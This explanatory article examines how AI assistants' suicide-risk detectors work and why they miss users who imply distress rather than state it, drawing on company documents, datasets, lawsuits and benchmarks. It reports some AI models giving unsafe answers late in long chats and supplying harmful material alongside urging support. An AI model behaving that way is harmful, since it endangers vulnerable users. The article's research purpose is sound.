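# Do AI crisis detectors miss users who express distress in atypical ways?

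## How does an AI assistant decide that a user is in crisis?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are computer programs that answer messages in ordinary language. People use them for schoolwork and coding, but some also write about grief, loneliness and thoughts of suicide, so the companies have added crisis detectors. A crisis detector is any part of an assistant that assesses whether a user may be suicidal or self-harming. Its output can change the assistant's reply, put a helpline on the screen or lead the company to alert someone the user knows.

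Users at the same risk of suicide can express distress in different ways. One may name suicide outright, while others mention only that they have stopped sleeping, make a flat joke about being a burden, or use a phrase that would worry people from their own community but few others. A detector that caught only the first user would protect people unevenly, and the company might never find out, since a missed conversation looks like any other in its records.

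*AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), describes clinicians' risk assessment as a judgment based on several kinds of signal. These include the person's language, with indirect signs such as feeling like a burden or feeling cut off from other people, and their circumstances, such as a recent loss or isolation. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier suicide attempts, but most AI systems have no access to that history and must rely on the text.

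Detectors have to give a yes or no answer about suicidal ideation, which is also hard to define precisely. The term means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people move back and forth along that range, sometimes within one conversation.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a user spends an hour getting help with a job application, then writes that they are worn out and that everyone would get on fine without them. The message does not mention suicide or self-harm, so a reader has to infer the user's distress.

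The assistant model, the large AI model that writes the replies, receives the user's message along with the earlier conversation and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company. How the model reacts depends on those instructions and on its training. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic says that Claude's system prompt contains guidance on sensitive conversations and that the company rewards the model for appropriate answers during training, a method called reinforcement learning. The assistant model is therefore already a kind of crisis detector, though it does not have to state whether the user is in crisis. An outsider can only guess from the reply what the model detected.

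The company may also run a separate classifier over the conversation. A classifier is an AI model, usually a small one, that sorts text into categories. It typically gives the text a score, such as a number between 0 and 1. The score is higher when the text looks more like the examples of suicidal or self-harming messages that the classifier's developers gave it.

The detector raises a flag when a message scores above a set threshold. Suppose the message about being worn out scores 0.35. If the company has set the threshold at 0.5, the detector doesn't flag the message, but at 0.3 it would. People at the company choose the threshold, and they can set different ones for different purposes, such as a low one for showing a helpline and a high one for contacting a relative.

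The result also depends on how much text the classifier is given. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish systems that analyze a single message from those that analyze a whole conversation or several conversations over time. On its own, the sentence about being worn out could come from anyone after a bad week, but it is more worrying if the same user wrote about giving away their dog the day before.

If the classifier flags a conversation, the company's software can hand it to a different model, show a banner with a helpline, or send the exchange to a human reviewer, who may decide to alert someone. The assistant model writes its reply whether or not the classifier raised a flag, so the reply and the classifier's result may not match. For example, the model may gently suggest a helpline in a conversation the classifier didn't flag, or write cheerfully about cover letters beneath a helpline banner.

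### What the companies say they run

A suicide and self-harm classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, and the site shows a banner when the classifier finds a moment where support might help. According to Anthropic, the banner directs users to helplines in their own country through ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The banner comes from "a separate detection system" rather than Claude itself, according to Anthropic's help page, *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Once shown, it does not reappear for about two hours, and using the resources does not affect the user's account. The banner may also link to a short safety plan from the nonprofit Koko.

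The classifier is designed to flag more than users at risk. Anthropic's formal protocol for these conversations also covers people who want advice on helping someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. By the company's standard, then, the classifier is not malfunctioning when it shows the banner to a novelist writing about these themes. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to people who do not need it than miss someone who does. That is sensible for a banner that users can dismiss with one click, but it makes the number of flags a poor measure of how many people are in danger.

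OpenAI describes a system with more parts, which it has added in stages. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) gives an early account. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language, and it ran classifiers that blocked rule-breaking replies. These classifiers checked what ChatGPT was about to write, not the user's state. OpenAI acknowledged that they had missed some content, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said it was adjusting the thresholds. It also acknowledged that the model's safeguards could weaken over a long exchange, so ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

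A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that when the system detected signs of acute distress, it would route the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at greater length before they answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that routing happens message by message and that the switch is temporary. Routing makes the initial detection more important, because a user whose distress the system misses also gets the less careful model.

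OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries to address risk that builds up slowly. These are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may bear on a serious safety concern. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when such a concern arises. For people who never say anything explicit, this looks like the most promising of OpenAI's measures, since a run of faint signs can add up to a clear one. But a summary exists only if the model judged the earlier signs worth noting. If it doesn't recognize someone's way of describing despair in one conversation, ChatGPT will have no note of it in later ones. OpenAI had the summaries rated for relevance and accuracy, and both ratings were high, but they covered only the notes the model wrote, so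 they are little help in judging what it missed.

Trusted Contact goes furthest, because it brings in another person. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. After that the procedure runs as follows:

1. An automated system picks up talk of self-harm that looks serious enough to put the user's safety in doubt.
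2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. The company aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm came up and that it would be good to check in. It includes no details of the chat.

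Parents can get similar notices about a teenager whose account they have linked to their own. OpenAI again has a small team review what the automated system finds and contacts the parents if there are signs of acute distress.

This kind of human review can dismiss false alarms, but it cannot catch people the automated system missed, because reviewers never see those conversations. Review also requires staff, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Trusted Contact covers only people who signed up in advance. There may not be many of them, since Chatterjee (2026) noted in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may find the setup difficult.

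Google says more about what Gemini's users see than about how Gemini decides what to show them. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels of response. If a conversation suggests that the user needs mental health information, Gemini shows a panel headed "Help is available". If it indicates a possible suicidal or self-harm crisis, Gemini shows a simpler card that lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline with one touch, and this option stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. The two levels imply some grading of severity, but Jones Bell and Richardson do not explain how Gemini does it.

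Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public documents of six AI developers as of February 2026. They found that nearly all the developers had some policy on suicide and self-harm, but were less consistent in explaining clearly how they detect it and how they measure success. None of the company documents described above gives the threshold in use, the share of at-risk users the system finds, or a breakdown of that share by language or group.

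### Detecting is one thing, responding another

A person in danger can fail to get help because the detector missed them, or because it flagged them but nothing useful followed. The two failures may feel identical to the user, but they need different fixes, and much of the evidence on chatbots and suicide does not distinguish between them.

A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, illustrates the difference between detecting a crisis and responding to it. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, his family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%, but that no safety protocol ended the conversations or redirected him to human help. Fortune (2025) also reported the figure of 377. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death and said in a court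 filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

These claims come from opposing sides in litigation, but both can be true because they concern different parts of the system. The flags came from a classifier, and the suggestions to seek help came from the assistant model. If the complaint is right, the system detected at least some signs of crisis but did not respond strongly enough. The threshold for acting also makes a large difference. A rule that acted on every flag would have acted on 377 messages, while one that required 90% confidence would have acted on 23 of them, about 6%.

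More recent research has reached similar conclusions. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, by the reporter Nix (2026), summarises findings that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Treating the referral rate in such a study as a detection rate would therefore understate how well chatbots detect distress.

The main safety metric in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) checks whether the model produced forbidden content. If a user asking for help with a cover letter says they are worn out and nobody would miss them, a reply with three tips for a better letter would pass, even though it misses the user's distress. Anthropic's published scores also measure the quality of the model's replies, not the accuracy of the classifier that triggers the banner.

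Outside researchers also may not be testing the product people use, because most of them send messages through the API, the interface that lets programmers reach a model directly. Transluce, a research organisation that published a large evaluation of mental health conversations in August 2026, obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the APIs differ from the consumer apps. Anthropic's banner, for example, is part of its consumer app, so a test through the API can show that Claude overlooked a worrying message but not whether the banner would have appeared.

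Notices to parents are even harder to judge from outside. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report of alerts that never arrived. An alert could be missing because the classifier scored the messages too low, a reviewer decided against sending it, or it was sent but never reached the parent. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, says the public does not know how often OpenAI's systems fail to send alerts when they should.

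### Recall, false alarms and the detection gap

Recall is the share of people truly at risk whom the detector flags. Those it does not flag are misses, or false negatives. The false-alarm rate is the share of people *not* at risk whom it flags anyway. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, so a company cannot improve one without worsening the other unless it builds a better detector.

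Because real risk is rare in ordinary conversations, even a good detector raises mostly false flags. If 150 of 100,000 conversations, each with a different person, involve real risk, a good detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 135 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| No real risk | about 999 | about 98,851 | 99,850 |
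| Total | about 1,134 | about 98,866 | 100,000 |

The detector finds 135 of the 150 people and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,850, or about 999 people. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 135 out of roughly 1,134, or 12%.

Precision depends heavily on what share of the people screened are at risk. If the same detector screened 100,000 conversations from a clinic where 15% of patients are at risk, it would find 13,500 of 15,000 and raise only 850 false alarms, so 94% of its flags would be correct. A classifier that looks excellent on a research dataset with many at-risk people can therefore overwhelm reviewers with false alarms once a company runs it on everybody. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same comparison with rare diseases and concludes that useful recall requires tolerating some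 false positives. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reported that the company also accepted that some of its alerts to parents would be false. The harm those false alarms do limits how far a company can lower the threshold.

A detector with an overall recall of 90% can still have a detection gap, meaning a difference in recall between groups of people, or ways of speaking, at the same level of real risk. Suppose that 100 of the 150 people at risk express themselves in ways the detector handles well, and it finds 95 of them. The other 50 express themselves differently, and it finds 40. Overall recall is still 90% (135 of 150), but it is 95% for the first group and 80% for the second. The second group makes up a third of the people at risk but accounts for 10 of the 15 misses. To detect this gap, the company would need to know which group each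 person belonged to and who was truly at risk.

Equal risk matters here because a detector would be expected to catch more people in a group that was closer to an attempt, so a difference in recall would not by itself show that it handles the other group's language badly. Real risk is also much less certain than in a worked example. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Studies of detectors have to use a proxy for risk, such as a clinician's rating or a later hospital visit.

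The second group in the example expresses distress in an atypical way, meaning one unlike the examples developers used to build the detector. Describing despair as exhaustion or chest pain may be ordinary where a user comes from, but it is still atypical for a classifier that learned from people who wrote "I feel suicidal".

### What OpenAI's count leaves out

In the best-known estimate of how common these conversations are, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News gave the figure as a number of people in its headline, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The worked example's 150 in 100,000 is the same proportion, though OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users, not of conversations.

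That estimate includes only explicit signs, so it leaves out anyone who only hints. OpenAI's second figure, 0.05% of messages, includes implicit signs, but it has a different denominator and covers ideation as well as intent, so subtracting one figure from the other does not give the number of people who hint.

A count like this covers only cases the detectors flagged, so it leaves out the ones they missed and includes any false alarms that got through. The post describes no correction for either. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably, and that its estimates might shift as its methods improved.

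The consequences are worse for comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups of a million users each include 2,000 people at real risk. If the detector identifies 90% of them in the first group and 60% in the second, with no false alarms, the company will count 1,800 people in the first and 1,200 in the second. The second group will look a third less troubled only because the detector misses more of its people at risk.

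## Why would a detector miss some people more than others?

A detector can miss some groups more than others even if it has no data on which group a user belongs to. To build a classifier, developers collect texts, label each one as suicidal or not, train a model to reproduce the labels, and set a threshold for flagging. A reasonable choice at any of these stages can make some people easier to miss. Most of the evidence comes from public research datasets, because outsiders can inspect them. AI companies' own data may be better or worse.

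### Whose words developers collect

Messages from people at risk are rare, so researchers often look for them by searching for particular words. Li and Zhao (2025), in *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset*, write that most studies of suicidal ideation detection have built their datasets this way. For *Beyond text*, a study of suicide risk on the discussion site Reddit, researchers searched public forums for 25 words and phrases, then labelled the results by hand. Although hand labelling can remove false matches, it can't recover posts that the search missed. The researchers acknowledge that their method may over-represent clear expressions of distress.

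Someone who writes only that they have stopped sleeping and feel like a weight on their family may never enter such a dataset. The classifier then has no examples of risk expressed this way. If the developers draw their test data from the same search, the test will also leave these people out, so the reported accuracy won't drop if the classifier misses them.

Researchers can avoid keywords by collecting every post from a forum about suicide, such as Reddit's r/SuicideWatch. But the people who post there already think of their feelings as suicidal and are willing to write under that heading. They may also write differently there than elsewhere. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Weibo users' posts in communities devoted to a mental disorder with posts on users' own timelines on the Chinese social network. Signs of symptoms were denser in the communities for all seven disorders.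 Conversations with an AI assistant are probably more like the timelines, since a user may mention despair while asking about something else.

A third method is to find people who say they have a diagnosis. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, searched Reddit for 41 first-person disclosure phrases combined with mental health terms. They found 83,140 candidate authors and kept 739 in the final analysis. This method suited their study of how people write before and after a disclosure, but it leaves out anyone who never discloses. They also cite a 2019 study by Ernala and colleagues, in which models trained on common social media proxies did poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis.

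The available data also leaves out many languages. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026), a review of datasets from sources other than social media, found that most were in English, with Chinese the next most common. None was in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text for training models.

### An early test by gender and race

In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) examined the gender and racial makeup of two Twitter datasets and how well classifiers performed for each group. They reported that nobody had measured this before. The classifiers were meant to detect depression, not suicidal ideation. The smaller dataset, CLPsych, had 475 people who had publicly disclosed a depression diagnosis and 475 comparison users. Multitask, which partly overlapped with CLPsych, had 1,400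 of each.

Neither dataset recorded race, so Aguirre and colleagues used software to infer race and gender from users' tweets, keeping only users whose inferred labels had a confidence level above 95%. They compared the demographics of these users with an estimate of the demographics of US Twitter users who would have depression. Women and White people were over-represented in both datasets, and Hispanic or Latino people were the most under-represented. The CLPsych training set contained no Hispanic or Latino men.

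The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Aguirre and colleagues had so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users that they pooled them as "people of color". The last column gives the scores after training on a version of Multitask with equal numbers from each group.

| Group | CLPsych | Multitask | Multitask, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
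| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of color | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of color | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

In each dataset, one group's F1 score was far lower than the others', but it was a different group each time. Women of color had the lowest score in CLPsych and the highest in Multitask. Because the samples were small and software inferred people's race, the study is weak evidence about which group a classifier will fail. It is better evidence that a decent average can hide a very poor result for one group. F1 also counts both misses and false alarms, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the classifier missed more people.

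Adding people from the missing groups did not fully solve the problem. Balancing Multitask narrowed the gap mostly by making the classifier worse for everyone else. In CLPsych, errors remained higher for people of color even when each group contributed the same number of users, possibly because the signals of depression differed between groups. Earlier research had linked depression with frequent use of words such as "I" and "we", but Aguirre and colleagues found no such link among people of color in CLPsych, or among men of color in Multitask. A model that relied on those words would have less evidence for detecting depression in these users.

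These were simple classifiers, based largely on word counts and averaged word meanings, and their scores are weak evidence of how today's models perform. But *The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026), an audit of label bias in mental health datasets, still cites the study as evidence that such models behave differently across demographic groups.

### What annotators count as risk

Once developers have the texts, annotators decide which ones show risk. Their written guidelines often make them less likely to label implied distress as risk. Li and Zhao use four levels, and the lowest covers posts with no explicit suicidal expression, so a post that conveys deep despair without mentioning suicide goes there. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (Yang, Leonard and colleagues, 2025) defines its lowest level in much the same way. Annotators for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a set of test posts labelled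 by clinicians, were told to avoid assigning a label unless there were clear indicators.

Such rules reduce guesswork and help annotators agree, but they also train a classifier to treat messages that only imply distress as safe. If the test data follow the same rules, correctly flagging such a message counts as a false alarm.

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) instead uses a psychiatrist's definition of ideation that includes hopelessness and feeling like a burden. The same message could therefore count as ideation in that dataset but be rated below ideation in Li and Zhao's.

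The annotators' backgrounds matter too. Yang and colleagues' team consisted of a computer science faculty member and four computer science undergraduates. Their kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.56. *RSD-15K* (2025) reports better agreement and attributes it partly to its annotators' similar backgrounds. But high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, because people with similar backgrounds can make the same mistake. If none of them knows an idiom of distress, they may all agree that it is harmless. They could also all misread men's messages, or messages in African American English if none of them speaks it.

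Replacing human annotators with an AI model does not remove the problem. Jin and colleagues used Qwen3, a large language model, to find posts with explicit evidence of a disorder, such as a diagnosis or treatment. Three researchers checked 200 of its decisions and found that it had caught 83% of the posts they would have counted. The 18 misses more often involved implicit references to oneself, passing mentions of medication, or reports by relatives. The model's recall over the whole dataset could be lower, because it had accepted half of the checked posts, probably a much larger share than it accepted overall.

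*SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used votes from 17 models to label the risk level of 11,189 conversations from Chinese group chats about suicide, and excluded the 36.1% on which too few models agreed. This makes the remaining labels more dependable but probably also removes many of the hardest cases. Those could include many people at real risk, since 37.6% of the high-risk samples it analysed contained only implicit signals.

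### When the label stands for something else

Annotating thousands of posts is slow, so researchers often use an existing label. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (2024) labelled all 18,566 posts from r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and about 19,000 posts from other forums as non-suicidal. The other forums included ones for social anxiety, bipolar disorder and personal confessions, where some people at risk might well post. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) offers the same collection as a standard test. Two people checked about 2% of its posts, counting as suicidal only those with overt intent, past attempts or concrete plans.

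*Robin* (2022), another Reddit dataset, tested how well a forum's name works as a label. Readers judged whether each of 1,000 posts came from someone who was suicidal. Most readers said no for 102 of 500 posts from the suicide forum, and yes for 13 of 500 posts from elsewhere. The 102 mislabeled posts would make a classifier flag too many people. The 13 matter more for misses, because their labels teach the classifier to treat the people who wrote them as safe.

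Forum labels also give a classifier a shortcut. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) checked how often posts named the condition their forum was about. It warned that a classifier could appear good at detecting anxiety just by matching the word, so it tested every model a second time with the condition words deleted.

*Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines the assumption that hospital records are more trustworthy because a clinician has met the patient. It uses ScAN, a dataset of 12,759 clinical notes from 697 stays at a Boston hospital, with labels on passages about suicide attempts and suicidal ideation. The paper traces how the choices of ScAN's builders shaped those labels.

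| Choice | Effect on the data |
|---|---|
| Select hospital stays by diagnosis codes for suicide or overdose | Patients without a code are absent. By one estimate, codes capture about 3% of suicidal ideation and 19% of attempts. |
| Use only clinicians' notes, from 24 types of section | Patients' words appear only if a clinician recorded them. Questionnaires and messages from patients are missing. |
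| Rely on one annotator, with a physician reviewing 2.6% of the notes | The labels largely reflect one person's reading. |
| Label each hospital stay as a single episode | Past and present can blur: 27.8% of passages labelled as present ideation had words about the past nearby. |
| Merge "unsure" with "negative" when training the companion model | Unclear cases join those in which the notes rule out a suicide attempt. |

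The choice of codes probably leaves more people out of the data than any other factor. If a patient came in with chest pain and the clinician never asked about suicide, the patient would have no relevant code and would not be included. Garg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that clinicians vary in how they ask, and that some phrase the question in a way that encourages patients to say no.

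Merging the labels has a more direct effect. Annotators labeled 2,237 of the 14,048 passages about possible attempts (16%) as "unsure", and a model trained on the merged data learns to treat that doubt as a "no". Blurring past and present would be more likely to cause false alarms, because the model might flag an episode from years ago.

Garg and colleagues show how a detection gap could enter a dataset, but they don't measure one. They did not train a classifier, so the errors they expect are predictions. They also could not compare racial groups, because no group other than White patients had more than 22 admissions in the records they analysed. Some of their measurements are rough. They searched for words such as "previous" within three sentences, which can pick up words unrelated to suicide. A stricter tool, which checked whether the word applied to the labelled passage, found references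 to the past in 12.5% of present-ideation passages instead of 27.8%.

A detector's labels can also come from a company's content policy. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for content such as self-harm, on 516 r/SuicideWatch posts that a psychiatrist had graded on a four-level scale. The service separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones well, with an F1 of 0.86. Its average F1 across the four levels was only 0.395, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 0.562 when given written clinical criteria. The same psychiatrist wrote those criteria and labelled the posts, which probably favoured Claude. The moderation service mostly erred by rating posts too severely, so this is not evidence that it misses people. All the posts came from a suicide forum, so the test could not show how the service handles a hint of distress in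 an ordinary conversation.

### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a classifier gives people who are not at risk an average score of 0. At-risk people in group A average 2, because the training data contained many messages like theirs. At-risk people in group B average only 1.3. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie within 1 point of that group's average.

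The company sets the threshold at 1 for everyone, and the classifier never uses a group label. A group's recall is the share of its bell curve above the threshold, which is Φ(μ − t), where μ is the group's average score, t is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Recall is Φ(2 − 1), or 84%, for group A and Φ(1.3 − 1), or 62%, for group B. Out of 100 people at risk in each group, the detector misses 16 in A and 38 in B.

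| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall, group A | Recall, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 69% | 42% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 24% |

Raising the threshold lowers group B's detection rate relative to group A's. At a threshold of 2, the detector finds people in group A twice as often as people in group B. If the company set a higher threshold for alerting a relative than for showing a helpline, group B's relative disadvantage would be greater for the alert.

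This gap could go unnoticed in overall recall, which would be 82% at a threshold of 1 if group B made up a tenth of the at-risk people in the test data.

Real scores are less tidy than these bell curves. Krishnan and colleagues found that the moderation service's scores for different levels of severity overlapped so much that no fixed threshold cleanly separated one level from the next.

### What changes when a large model reads the whole conversation

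A large language model should depend less on keywords and suicide forums because it has learned from a vast range of general text. It may recognise an expression of despair that appears in no suicide dataset. Wang and colleagues tested this by masking the suicide-related words in their group chats. The F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell only from 72.0 to 70.1 out of 100, while that of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, fell from 32.5 to 18.5. In early 2025, *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* reported that language models could handle explicit suicidal content but struggled with implicit expressions.

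Reading more of the conversation should also help. Li and Zhao's annotators rated 500 Reddit posts in isolation, then rated them again alongside the same user's two previous posts and the replies to them. The extra context raised 171 ratings and lowered none, partly because any mention of past self-harm or a past attempt raises the level under the rating rules. Still, a detector given only the latest post would have lacked the evidence behind those 171 changes. Models tested on Wang and colleagues' chats also often failed to recognise suicide attempts until they had processed most of the conversation.

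Models do not always make good use of the extra text, however. Li and Zhao also asked models to predict the risk level of a user's next post. Adding other people's comments to the earlier posts raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.57 to 0.60, but lowered the F1 of the small model Qwen3-4B from 0.53 to 0.47.

Developers can also change a large model's definition of risk without relabelling thousands of posts, for example by writing in its instructions that feeling like a burden counts as a sign of risk. But some cases are still hard to judge. In Krishnan and colleagues' test on Reddit posts, ideation was the hardest level for every method, including models with detailed clinical criteria.

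The labelling problem is likely to persist, because people still write the instructions, rate the model's answers during training and decide what counts as correct in a test. If they don't recognise an idiom of distress, they may mark an answer wrong for treating it as serious. The threshold problem also remains, because even a model that never reports a score will mention a helpline in some cases and not in others. It will do so less often for people whose distress it classifies as milder.

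Improving the conversational model may also leave a separate risk classifier unchanged. In Ash, a mental health app described in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), only the risk classifier can trigger the crisis banner, and it reads the user's messages but not the conversational model's output.

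## Do today's assistants notice distress that is only implied?

In principle, a large language model can recognise despair without seeing the word "suicide". *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, from February 2025, was an early test of whether models do so in practice. It tested detection and response separately, and eight widely used models struggled with both. Its 1,308 test cases of implicit suicidal ideation drew partly on the Death/Suicide Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people link themselves with death without asking them directly, and partly on research into negative automatic thoughts, the reflexive pessimism common in depression.

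AI companies have released several generations of models since then. Newer tests use longer and more realistic conversations, and in most of them assistants still handle explicit distress better than implied distress. The size of the gap is hard to establish because many of these tests score only the reply, which may not show what the model detected.

### Warning signs inside an ordinary request

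Some of the clearest misses occur when a user asks for something practical. *Introducing CARE* reports a test in which Rosebud, the maker of a journaling app, ran 41 models ten times on each of five scenarios. In the scenario that models failed most often, a user mentions a personal setback and then asks a factual question that would be harmless from most people but is worrying from someone in that state. In 86% of the runs of this scenario, the model simply answered the question.

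Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1 responded to the possible danger in every run. The overall success rate of 14% represents about 57 of 410 runs, and these three models account for 30 of them. The other 38 models succeeded in only about 7% of their runs. They included versions of GPT-4o from 2024, so the overall rate is a poor guide to current assistants. The three perfect scores are also weak evidence that those models understand hints in general, because the scenario came from published research that developers could have used in training.

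Transluce ran a far larger test, published in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and scored 14 behaviours. The models dated from May 2024 to July 2026, so Transluce could compare older and newer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

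Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, most models helped too readily with such tasks when they should have noticed that the user was in distress. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that."

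A user who implies distress through a story may mention suicide repeatedly, but the model still has to infer that the story is about the user. It also has to avoid assuming that everyone who writes fiction about suicide is in distress.

In some of the failures, though, the model detected some sign of danger. Axios also reported that newer models increasingly combine helpful and harmful content in one reply, for example by urging the user to seek support while still supplying the harmful material. Older models were more likely to supply it without expressing any concern.

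### Did the model miss it, or just not mention it?

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations, using messages that licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors had written in the voice of a distressed user. It scored detection and response separately and, like the research Nix described, found that models were better at detecting distress than at responding to it.

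An AI model drafted about ten criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and a clinician revised them. A criterion might require the reply to recognise a particular danger or name a suitable crisis line. Three AI judges decided by majority whether the final reply met each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges' verdicts matched those of individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians' verdicts matched one another.

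The scores below are the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

| What the reply had to do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the weakest model at identifying distress, meeting only 20.2% of the criteria for it. Most of the other models did far better, and fell short more in how they responded after identifying it.

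A stricter measure counts only replies that met every identification criterion. Rein and colleagues ran each of the 25 models three times on the 713 conversations that had the criteria needed for this measure, which produced 53,475 replies. Of these, 36,337 (68%) fully identified the distress. The other 32% were not necessarily missed crises, because a reply could recognise that someone was in danger but fail a criterion about the cause.

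Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as identifying distress. They gave the same verdict on only 75% of these criteria, the lowest agreement in any category. Rein and colleagues attribute this to their guidelines, which didn't specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could simply act on it. A model that calmly asked whether the user was safe might pass with one clinician and fail with another.

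In 35.3% of the replies that fully identified the distress, the model missed at least one step that a clinician had specified for getting help. Rein and colleagues read 200 of these conversations and found that the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, though the advice was usually incomplete or too general. They cite similar findings from a test of ten models with VERA-MH, another set of simulated conversations. Detection was the strongest area there too, and no model scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care.

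Another experiment by Rein and colleagues suggests that models often leave distress unmentioned because they don't prefer replies that mention it. The researchers showed each of 22 models pairs of replies, matching one of its own that had failed a criterion with another that met it. They asked which reply was better, then stated the criterion and asked which reply met it. For identification criteria, inability to pick out the reply that met the criterion explained only 3.5% of the lost score. Another 79% came from cases where the model could pick out that reply but did not choose it as the better one. However, choosing between finished replies is easier than noticing a hint unprompted, so the experiment probably understates how often models fail to notice distress.

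Judd, Vaz and colleagues' 2026 conference paper, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, shows that a model's reply can be misleading evidence of whether it detected risk. The study tested OLMo-2-32b, an open research model rather than a major consumer assistant. In July 2025, 43 US therapists and trainees played five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, in a different order. The participants wrote the messages in their own words and assessed 829 replies.

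Judd and colleagues estimated that the model would explicitly acknowledge the risk 85% of the time if a conversation opened with past self-harm, but only 27% if it opened with past suicidal thoughts. Their odds ratios imply about 48% for hopelessness. But the odds that the model would name a specific source of help were 27 times as high for past suicidal thoughts as for hopelessness, and 40 times as high for a past attempt.

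The model was therefore less likely to acknowledge past suicidal thoughts than hopelessness, but much more likely to respond to them with a specific source of help. The referrals suggest that it was better at detecting the more explicit disclosure, although scoring acknowledgment alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. When users expressed only hopelessness, the model nearly always responded with empathy and general advice to seek support, but it was much less likely to give them a specific referral.

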